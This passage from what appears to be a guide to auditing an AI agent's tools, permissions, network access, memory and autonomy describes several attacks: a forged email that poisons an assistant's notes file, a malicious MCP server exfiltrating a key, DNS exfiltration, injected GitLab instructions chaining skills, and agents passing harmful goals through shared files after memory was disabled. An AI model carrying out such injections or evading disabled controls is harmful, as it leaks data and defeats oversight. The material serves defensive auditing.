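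Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and leave out others. Once the template covered an output filter, it would be hard to justify leaving out the harness, the tools and everything connected to them. Their reasoning makes sense for a standard that many kinds of organisation should be able to follow. But an assessor would see the same completed template whether a company used the model in a chat window or in an agent with access to the payroll.

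In comments to NIST, Zhao proposed that a model's documentation also include the versions of the agent's tool definitions. This would show an assessor which tools the developer had in mind, but not which permissions a deployer had attached to them. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and has said the next revision may be the final one. It then plans to submit the text to the committees that write international standards, where it could still change. Use of the standard would be voluntary.

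### A first draft for the invoice assistant

The auditor of the invoice assistant can now start the inventory from the manuals. For each entry, the auditor needs to record the source document, its version and date, and whether it describes the company's actual setting, a default or only an option.

A documented default may not apply to every session. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's agents require approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. If the invoice company's harness works similarly, an auditor who copied "approval required" from the manual could be wrong about every session that an incoming email starts. The draft entry should therefore read "approval available, on by default, company setting unknown", and the harness engineers can supply the setting.

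The mail provider's documentation would list the permissions a service account can hold, but IT would have to export the ones this account holds. The container software's manual would describe how to switch off network access, but the network team would have to show whether anyone had done so.

The auditor may also find affordances in the documentation that are missing from the company's own description. The company lists five tools, all of which its harness runs. If the model developer also offers a web search that runs on the developer's servers, the auditor would find it in the developer's manual. The auditor should then ask the harness engineers whether the assistant's requests to the model turn it on.

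## Recording tools, permissions and network access

The auditor has used the manuals to draft an account of what the invoice assistant might be able to do, and now has to replace the defaults and options in it with the company's actual settings, starting with tools, permissions and network access. A single action can depend on all three. For the assistant to look for a purchase order, the harness has to offer the model `search_files`, the service account needs permission to read the folder, and the network has to carry the request to the file store. Different teams usually run these systems, so the auditor can often use one team's records to find gaps in another's.

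### Tools

Many harnesses get their tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that each offer one or more tools to a model. According to the standard's *Tools* section (2026), the harness sends a server a `tools/list` request and the server replies with a definition of each tool. Each definition contains a name, a description, an input schema and sometimes *annotations*, labels that describe the tool's behaviour. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness forwards the call to the server.

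For each tool, the auditor should record the full definition, the server that supplies it, where the tool runs and which credential it uses. The server's reply is better evidence than its source code, because a tool defined in the code may never reach a model. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies 19 reported faults in which tools were missing, duplicated or otherwise unusable.

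An auditor and an assistant may receive different lists of tools from the same server, because the server may return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The auditor therefore needs the list returned for the assistant's own credential. Long lists arrive in pages, and a script that ignores the marker for the next page records only the first page. Tools on different servers can also share a name, because the standard calls for unique names only within one server. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found repeated tool names in 73% of 10,831 MCP servers, so each entry needs the server's address as well as the tool's name. It also needs a date, because the list can change while the deployment runs.

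Even a complete set of replies omits tools that don't come from MCP servers, such as a web search that runs on the model developer's computers. So the best single source is an actual request from the harness to the model, because that request has to define or switch on every tool the model can call.

If a tool's name appears in the run logs but not in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. This check misses tools the model has never called, and it relies on the harness's logs unless the company has another record. The version of the standard that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July requires every request sent over HTTP to include the tool's name in a header. A gateway between the harness and the server can log that name without reading the rest of the message, which gives the auditor a second record that the harness didn't write.

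### What schemas and annotations establish

A schema limits a tool's inputs but may reveal little about its effects. One of the standard's examples is a tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query. The schema accepts any query. Whether the model can delete a table depends on the database account the tool uses, which the schema doesn't mention. The auditor should mark every input that another program will interpret as a query, a command or a web address, because the tool's effects depend on what that program is permitted to do.

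The auditor should also check that tools' descriptions are accurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code in public MCP servers, some of which revealed unsafe behaviour. The mismatches are not necessarily deliberate, since a developer may change the code and forget to update the description. For the tools that matter most to a claim, the auditor should read the code or ask someone who maintains it.

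Four of the standard's annotations concern behaviour, and each has a default that applies when the developer leaves it out:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment (default: false)
- `destructiveHint`: the tool's changes may destroy something rather than only add to it (default: true)
- `idempotentHint`: a harness can safely repeat a call with the same inputs (default: false)
- `openWorldHint`: the tool interacts with outside entities rather than a closed set (default: true)

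A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains why the names of tool annotations end in "hint". A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, and the annotation won't stop the tool from deleting them. The standard therefore requires harnesses to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. When the project first considered the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project settled on using hints for decisions such as when to show a confirmation prompt. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

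Accurate annotations can also leave out what matters to a claim. The invoice assistant's `read_mail` changes nothing, so its developer could honestly call it read-only, but it gives the model text written by anyone who can email the company. The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on whether the developer counts everything beyond the machine as "outside" or only what is beyond the company's network. An annotation belongs in the inventory as the developer's statement, with a separate field for the component that enforces any limit. If a tool has no annotations, as is common, the auditor should use the pessimistic defaults.

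### Why one code tool leaves the list open

The assistant's `run_python` tool takes one input, the text of a program. No list of its effects can be complete, because the model can write a new program for each call. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user provides the login, or through a code tool if the user provides an access token. An auditor who looked only for a Drive tool could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had no way to reach the files.

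For a code tool, the auditor should record the limits around it instead of listing its functions. These include the folders the program can read and write, the passwords and keys it can find, the other programs installed beside it, and its network connections. The auditor should do the same for a tool that controls a browser or a whole computer.

Stein's study indicates how common such tools are. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by their direct effect on the world.

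| Category | What the tool does | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Accesses and reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or plans | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the model | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Stein also separated tools for one constrained environment, such as a company's service, from general-purpose tools, such as browsers and code interpreters. General-purpose tools make up 14.3% of the collection but 45.4% of downloads. An auditor is therefore quite likely to find at least one general-purpose tool, whose functions no one can list.

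The download figures only roughly indicate how much the tools are used. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records. These records count installations rather than calls, and Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Human experts agreed with the model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, and with its judgement of generality 72% of the time. The study also leaves out private tools, which a company's own agents may depend on.

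These categories can help an auditor decide which tools to examine first, but a perception tool may still be very important. Stein points out that agents are more likely to encounter manipulative instructions when they read the open web.

### Permissions

A tool has little effect on an outside service unless the service accepts its credential. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without having its password. An authorization server issues the program a *token*, a piece of data that the program sends with each request. The token carries one or more *scopes*, such as "read mail" or "send mail", and the service refuses requests that fall outside them.

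The effect of a scope also depends on whose identity the token represents. With *delegated* access, the program acts for a signed-in person and can normally reach only what both the scopes and that person's rights allow. With a service account, the program acts as itself, so no individual's rights limit it. In some mail systems, the same "read mail" scope lets a program read one mailbox under delegated access and every mailbox in the company under a service account.

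Microsoft warns in its guidance on agent identities that teams often fail to establish whether an agent acts as itself, on behalf of a user, or as a mix of the two. After an incident, they may find that their logs record which tool ran but not who authorized the action. The invoice assistant always uses its service account. If that account can read the payroll folder, a clerk without payroll access could search the folder through the assistant.

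For each credential, the auditor should record the identity, the person responsible, the scopes and the expiry date, and then compare what the task needs with what the company has granted. Microsoft recommends limiting access by resource, type of data and operation, and the comparison can use the same divisions. For example, the export from the identity system might give the following results for the invoice assistant.

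| Tool | What the task needs | What the account has | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Read the finance mailbox | Read every mailbox | All other mailboxes |
| `search_files` | Read invoices and purchase orders | Read and write the whole file store | All other folders, and all writing |
| `send_mail` | Write to known suppliers | Send to any address | All other recipients |

The record should include the account's excess permissions even if the current tools can't use them. `search_files` can't write files, but the account's write permission would matter as soon as someone added a tool that could, or if `run_python` had access to the same credential.

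An account's permissions are recorded in the identity system and in the services that accept its credential, rather than in the tool's settings. Auditors can easily miss rights that an account inherits from a group, keys that several agents share, and "temporary" access with no end date. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent broad read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the new task requires. If a service's access log shows a successful request that the permissions in the inventory wouldn't allow, the auditor has missed a permission or another credential.

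### Where the list of needed permissions comes from

The identity system can show what the company granted, but someone has to judge what the task needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each MCP server come with a *manifest*, a file that lists the kinds of access the server requires. These can include files, network connections, operating-system commands, devices such as cameras, and environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys). A separate component runs the server in a container and blocks all other access. The manifest lists only general kinds of access, such as outgoing network connections, and the user approves the particular folder or web address when the server starts.

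Bühler and colleagues tested the idea on 296 popular servers by having language models write manifests from the servers' source code. Of these manifests, 83% included outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables and 74% reading files.

The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review and report an accuracy of 80.9%, but 74% of the requests received no answer. The paper's percentages correspond to 17 manifests that developers accepted and 4 that they rejected. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.5%). Much of this agreement concerns access that neither version listed, because a typical server needs only a few of the possible kinds. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest omitted access that the person had included.

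A company that enforces a manifest will probably discover a missing permission, because the server will fail when it tries to use it. Unnecessary permissions cause no such failure. One developer who reviewed a manifest noticed that it allowed a server to read files, although the server only called web services. Without that review, the extra permission could have stayed in place indefinitely. Someone who knows the task therefore needs to review the "needed" column of an inventory, even if software produced the first version.

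### Permissions that users grant

In many products, users rather than administrators decide some of what an agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 papers and systems that propose ways for users to control agents, and analyses how each one lets a user specify a policy, turns it into internal rules and enforces them.

The auditor needs evidence about each of these steps. If a user writes "don't share my passport number" and a language model converts the sentence into rules, the inventory should contain both the sentence and the rules. It should also identify what enforces the rules, which could be ordinary code, a second AI model that reviews actions, or a user who answers prompts. Unlike ordinary code, an AI reviewer may give different answers to the same request, and text in the material it reviews might mislead it. None of the 21 proposals fully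 combined low user effort, formally defined policies and predictable enforcement.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products tended either to ask users for frequent decisions or to rely on an AI reviewer that offered little explanation or control. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. They could not inspect the internal rules of any of the five because all are closed source. An auditor of such a product can record the settings the user sees but should mark the internal rules as unknown.

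Saved answers to permission prompts are easy to overlook. If a user once chose "always allow", the agent has a standing permission that may not appear in anything an administrator exports.

### Finding excess permissions automatically

Comparing needed and granted access by hand is practical for five tools but slow for a company with thousands of agents. CatchBench, by Zhao and colleagues, tests how well software can find unneeded access from a configuration alone. It contains 1,187 configurations from six sources, with labels for the declared tools or permissions that each task did not need.

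They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are excessive) and recall (the share of excessive items that the method flags).

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose an agent has ten permissions and needs six of them. A program that flags all ten as unneeded has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57, even though its output doesn't help the auditor choose which to remove. A useful method has to score higher than this.

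Across all the CatchBench configurations, flagging everything scores 0.601. A scanner that combines five simple rules scores 0.654, with a recall of 0.910. These figures imply a precision of about 0.51, compared with 0.43 for flagging everything, so nearly half of the scanner's warnings are false. On the 1,182 configurations that both assessed, a language model scored 0.695 and the scanner scored 0.648.

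The pooled score hides large differences between the sources. The same language model scored 0.990 on one source, but between 0.362 and 0.744 on the three sources whose labels came from other language models. The researchers also had to use different methods to decide what counted as excessive.

| Source | How the researchers identified excess | Difficulty in interpreting the score |
|---|---|---|
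| CrewAI and n8n (tools for building agents and workflows) | Two language models agreed that the task did not need the item | The two models agreed least often on these sources |
| MCP servers | Two language models agreed | The advantage over flagging everything depends on one large server |
| InjecAgent (a test of attacks on agents) | The attacker's tools counted as excess | The needed tool always comes first in the list |
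| SWE-agent (a software-writing agent) | The agent declared the item but did not use it in a recorded run | An agent may need an item that it did not use in that run |
| Synthetic configurations | The researchers added unneeded permissions | The score partly measures how they added them |

On InjecAgent, a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest finds all 510 excessive tools with no false positives. The rule ignores the tools' names and permissions, so its perfect score is no evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. On SWE-agent, the best method scores the same as flagging every tool. The pooled score combines these results, and the largest MCP servers affect it disproportionately because they declare so many tools.

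A company buying a scanner should therefore ask how well it performs on configurations like the company's own, and how a scanner that flagged everything would score on the same configurations. Even a good scanner is more useful for deciding which agents to review first than for concluding that an agent has no excess permissions. For the invoice assistant, the auditor can simply review every permission.

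### Network access

Permissions determine whether a service accepts a request, but the network must first let the request reach the service. A firewall with a *default-deny* rule blocks every connection except those on an allowlist. If the default is to allow, the firewall blocks only the destinations listed in its rules. The auditor should therefore record the default before the exceptions.

Allowlists often contain names such as `example.com`, while basic firewalls work with numerical addresses. A *name server* translates the names into addresses. AgentBound's container, for example, installs the MCP server's software, looks up the address of each permitted site, adds a firewall rule for each address, and blocks everything else. Installation happens before the restrictions apply, so an inventory of such a container needs one entry for start-up and another for normal running. Addresses can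 change, and unrelated websites sometimes share one, so a rule for an address may block the intended site or admit others.

A *proxy* is a program that forwards requests on behalf of other programs and can check the name of the requested site. It limits an agent only if the firewall also blocks connections that bypass the proxy.

A DNS lookup can send data out of the company's network. A program can put the data in the domain name it looks up, and the company's DNS server may forward the query to a server run by whoever controls that domain. An auditor who records only web connections would miss this route.

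Each network entry should state where the connection starts, its direction, its destination and the component that enforces the limit. Direction can be misleading when a tool "retrieves" a page, because the request also sends out the page's address, which can contain other data. The network team can export the firewall, proxy and name-server settings, and the harness engineers can supply any limits set inside the tools. For the invoice assistant, these records might produce the following entries.

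| Starting point | Direction and destination | Enforcing component |
|---|---|---|
| `run_python` container | No direct connections in or out | Firewall on the container's host |
| `run_python` container | Outward name lookups, for any name | None found |
| `fetch_url` | Outward requests to three domains, with pages returning | Check in the harness |
| `send_mail` | Outward email to any address | Approval step in the harness |
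| Harness | Outward requests to the model developer, with replies returning | Company firewall |

The limit on `fetch_url` applies only to that tool, and the auditor should ask whether the harness checks again when a permitted site redirects the request to another site. A remote MCP server needs its own entry in the inventory. The company's firewall can restrict the connection to that server but can't control where the server then sends the data. Traffic logs can reveal destinations missing from the inventory, but they won't show traffic that starts on someone else's computers.

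Bühler and colleagues tested network and file restrictions on a malicious MCP server they wrote to steal a private key. With no restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access also restricted, it could not read the key. The restricted container also stopped a maps tool that secretly switched to a different address. It did not stop a tool whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments still went through a permitted service. An allowlist entry restricts where a request may go, but not what it may ask for.

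The connection people are most likely to forget is the harness's own link to the model. If the invoice assistant's model runs on the model developer's servers, the harness sends every invoice's contents there, and no employee approves each transfer. Policy F-2 makes no exception for this, so the company's claim would be false from the first invoice. Before the audit begins, the company would have to run the model itself or add the developer to the policy as an approved recipient.

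## Recording memory and autonomy

The auditor can export the invoice assistant's tools, permissions and network rules from the systems that enforce them. Memory and autonomy are harder to record because each is partly a setting and partly a pattern of use. An export can show that the assistant has a notes file and that emails need approval, but not how the notes affect later work or whether staff read the emails before approving them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. For both memory and autonomy, the auditor therefore needs to record the setting, the component that enforces it, and dated evidence of how people and the agent use it.

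### Where an agent keeps information

A model works from its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time, which the harness assembles for each call. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that retain information over time, describes the window as volatile memory that is lost when the call ends. The next call includes earlier text only if the harness puts it back.

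Many harnesses also keep a store between sessions, such as a notes file or a database of facts about each user. The agent adds to the store in one session, and in a later session the harness loads it or the agent searches it.

Auditors can easily miss shared storage that wasn't designed as memory. If an agent can write to a file system or ticket queue and later read from it, it can leave information there for itself or another agent, even when the product's memory feature is off. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory interface, and some still passed the goals on through shared files.

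An agent can have several kinds of memory at once. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had a long-term memory file, daily logs, and several files of operating instructions that the harness added to the context window on every turn. Before the harness compressed a long conversation, it prompted the agent to save anything important, so the agent could move information from the context window to long-term memory without a user asking. The agents could edit all these files, including their own instructions. An auditor who recorded only the memory file would leave out the instruction files, which influenced every later turn.

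For each place where memory is stored, the auditor should record who can write to it, who can read it, how long its contents last, and whether they pass from one user or agent to another.

Outsiders can also write to the memory store if the agent copies text from their emails or web pages into it. The auditor should also ask whether the store records each item's source and what the item may influence, since a saved instruction can do more damage than a saved fact. Existing software may have no field for this information. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they reviewed addressed what authorizes a stored item to influence an action.

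People may be able to read stored items that they were never meant to see. The memory-security survey describes a store that pooled several users' entries and returned one user's entries to another. In experiments with synthetic users, the researchers could prevent this by dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each returned entry. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work showing that such leaks can arise from benign interactions alone.

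An item's actual retention period may also differ from the documented setting. Ding and colleagues note that an item's content can remain in summaries and search indexes made from it after the item is deleted, so the auditor also needs the retention period for those copies.

### How the notes file connects two sessions

Suppose that on Monday a clerk asks the invoice assistant to check an invoice. An email that appears to come from the supplier says its accounts team has a new address, and the assistant saves the address in its notes file. On Thursday, another clerk asks the assistant to query a different invoice from the same supplier. The assistant reads its notes and puts the new address on the draft.

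If Monday's email was a forgery, Thursday's query will go to a stranger. The second clerk has to approve it, but the recipient looks plausible and the forged email doesn't appear in Thursday's session. Every tool call that day is within the assistant's permissions, so an auditor who read only that day's log would find nothing wrong. To trace the address, the auditor needs the notes file, its history of changes and the source of each note.

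The auditor's memory entries might look like this.

| Place | Who can write | Who can read | How long it lasts | What it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The harness, using text from staff, emails, files and web pages | The model, during that session | Until the session ends; the harness's logs may keep a copy | Nothing directly |
| Notes file | The assistant, without approval; IT administrators | Every later session | No expiry date found | Sessions and users |
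| Disk in the `run_python` container | Programs the assistant writes | Later programs in the same container | Unknown; depends on when the platform rebuilds the container | Unknown |
| Finance mailbox | Anyone who can email it, including the assistant after approval | Finance staff and the assistant | The company's mail retention period | Sessions, users and the company's boundary |

The harness engineers can confirm which sessions load the notes file, and the platform team can say when it rebuilds the container. The auditor can test retention by asking the assistant to save a harmless marker in one session and then looking for it in another, preferably one run by a different member of staff.

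### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without involvement from its user, who may be a person or another agent. The paper names its five levels after the user's role, and each level implies something an auditor can look for in the product or its session records.

| Level | User's role | What an auditor can observe |
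|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is blocked, needs a credential or wants approval for a consequential action |
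| 5 | Observer | The user can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. A user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 3, the agent writes a plan, revises it after the user comments, and asks which areas of the literature to explore. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without consulting anyone. A developer can therefore change the level without changing what the model is able to do.

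The autonomy level is also a poor guide to which tools an agent has. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator. An agent with many tools may still ask for advice at every turn.

An auditor can often identify levels 1, 2 and 5 from the controls in the product. Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart because the difference depends on what the agent asks. In the example, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. The same chat window could support both, so the auditor needs records of real sessions.

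Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation* to determine an agent's level of autonomy. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reaches the threshold. The level depends on how much involvement the agent needed. This method has a serious drawback for an inventory because it measures the help an agent needs to succeed rather than the supervision the deployment requires. For example, an agent that fails most of its tasks without help may still be running unattended.

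### Scoring autonomy from code

In February 2025, researchers published a cheaper approach, in which raters assess an agent by reading its code instead of running it. The researchers tried it on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Raters score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy, mostly by checking particular settings in the code. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern the agent's impact, and the other three concern oversight.

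| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution is off | Code execution is off, but a system message tells the agent to execute a function | No setting turns code execution off |
| Environment | Code runs in a container, with no browser | Code runs in a container, with a browser | Code runs outside a container |
| Orchestration | At most one automatic round or reply | A limit above one | No limit set |
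| Human in the loop | The harness always asks for human input | It asks only at termination, or the agents' settings are mixed | It never asks |
| Observability | The developer has configured a display of the agent's activity | The code uses caching, logging or tracing | No logging or similar |

Three raters scored ten applications. Five were the AutoGen-dependent projects with the most stars on a code-sharing site, and five were others that the researchers considered significant. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so the defaults are a reasonable first guess about a deployment. One exception was Composio, whose code consistently overrode a default so that agents ran code outside the protected container.

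The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa, but only 0.30 for actions and 0.47 for observability. Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the applications. *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if raters assigned levels at random, using each level as often as they did overall. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

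Suppose three raters are unanimous about seven of ten applications and split two to one on the other three. On each split application, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so *P* = (7 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.8. If the 30 ratings are spread evenly over the three levels, *P*ₑ is 0.33 and kappa is 0.70. If 24 of the ratings are "higher" and 6 are "middle", *P*ₑ is 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.38, although the raters agree just as often.

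The two low kappa scores may partly reflect how similar the applications were. None of the ten scored "lower" on actions or observability, and *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) notes that measures like kappa are depressed when one rating dominates. The sample is also small, so in the second example, changing a single "middle" rating to make one more application unanimous would raise kappa from 0.38 to 0.52.

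Even with these reservations, the result for actions should concern anyone compiling an inventory. Whether an agent can run code is one of the most basic facts about a deployment, yet three people reading the same code did not reliably give the same score. The scoring rules may explain some of the disagreement. To score an application "higher", a rater has to establish that a setting is missing, which may mean searching the whole project. To score it "middle", the rater has to interpret a prompt.

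An auditor can reduce this problem by recording the setting, its value, and the file and version that contain it, and by asking a second person to complete the entry independently. Two people can check `code_execution_config=False` more easily than they can agree on whether the label "middle" applies. They could still agree on an incorrect entry if both missed the same file.

The choice of files can affect the result even when the raters are consistent. Naik and colleagues used language models to assess how well 30 public agent projects were engineered. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 projects received the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. These levels measure engineering maturity rather than autonomy, but an inventory compiled from code can also vary with the files chosen, so each entry should list the files its author read.

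Code has another limit as evidence of autonomy. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary source but note that it doesn't capture how the user and agent interact. For example, it can show that the harness asks for approval but not how people respond.

### How users change the level

The most detailed public measurements of how people respond come from Claude Code. Anthropic's February study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests people were moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

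The agent also worked longer without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. An auditor who observed a few typical sessions would miss the long runs that test a step limit.

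These figures describe one company's product, which people use mostly for programming. Other things changed besides users' experience. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The study shows that users change how they supervise an agent, but its percentages can't be applied to an invoice assistant.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

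A high approval rate is ambiguous, since most requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product.

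Independent evidence also suggests that people pay less attention over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people may not notice the change or want to admit it.

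The vendor can also change the autonomy level. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default in March was for Claude Code to ask before every file write and shell command. On 14 August, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The harness returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The default recorded in the AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code therefore no longer applies to many new sessions.

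The change did not affect users whose administrators had fixed a default in the organisation's managed settings. An autonomy entry should therefore state whether the deployer chose the value or inherited it, and who can override it. It should also include saved approvals, any bypass mode, and the share of recent sessions in which people used them.

A permitted form of autonomy may also go unused. Shapira and colleagues' agents could start work on their own through scheduled tasks and a check-in that the harness triggered every 30 minutes by default. They rarely used these features to pursue goals and usually asked people for instructions, perhaps partly because the scheduling software was faulty. The right entry for such an agent is "can start without a person; rarely does", because fixing the scheduler could suddenly change how often it starts work on its own.

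### Whether one level can describe a deployment

A single autonomy level is useful to someone who has to compare hundreds of agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given configuration and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. Because the certificate states a maximum rather than an average, an agent that usually asks for advice but sometimes acts alone would receive the higher level.

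The number means little unless the entry names the scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces another scale, on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy level" for a measure of capability, the most complex tasks at which an agent reaches a chosen success rate.

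A single deployment can also operate at several levels of autonomy, which is a more serious difficulty. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow or write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. The level can also differ between planning the work and carrying it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

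An autonomy level also doesn't show how much damage an unapproved action could do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. For example, a sent email is equally hard to recall whether or not a clerk approved it.

An autonomy level alone cannot support a lack-of-opportunity claim, because two deployments at the same level can differ on the one action that matters. For example, two invoice assistants might both be at level 4, but one asks for approval before every external email while the other asks only before payments. Policy F-2 requires approval before finance data leaves the company, so the second assistant violates it. A level is a reasonable summary for sorting a long list of agents, but the auditor should derive it from separate entries for each kind of action and keep those entries.

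For the invoice assistant, the entries might be as follows.

| Matter | Setting in configuration 14 | Evidence of use to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a session | Finance staff only | Who started each session, and whether any started automatically |
| Reading mail and files, fetching pages, running programs | No approval | Number and type of calls in each session |
| Writing to the notes file | No approval | Changes to the file, with dates and sources |
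| Sending email | Approval for each message | Share of messages rejected or edited; time between display and approval |
| Continuing without a check | Up to 50 steps | How often sessions reach the limit, and what staff do then |
| Changing these settings | Harness engineers | History of changes; any saved approvals or bypass modes |

The assistant is probably at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since staff mainly approve emails and check long runs. The auditor can learn more from the evidence about approvals than from the level. F-2 requires an employee to approve both the recipient and the content. If staff typically approve a message with a ten-page attachment within two seconds, the auditor has good reason to doubt that anyone is approving the content.

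## Working out what the recorded permissions allow in combination

An auditor can inventory every permission correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because permissions that are harmless separately may be harmful together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly document and draft a message about it. The agent has permission to retrieve the document, summarise it, draft the message and send it. If a misconfiguration or a planted instruction puts an outsider's address on the draft, the agent leaks the document without exceeding any permission. A control that checks each call separately would allow all four steps.

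In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The marketplace ClawHub scans each skill before publishing it. The skills that passed include one that inspects projects on the code-hosting site GitLab and another that installs and runs a project. If an agent has both, an attacker can write instructions in a public GitLab issue, wait for the agent to read them, and get it to run a project of the attacker's choice. The researchers identified 612 insecure combinations among 13,598 skills that had passed the scan. When they tested these combinations on nine pairings of agent software and model, an average of 79.2% worked.

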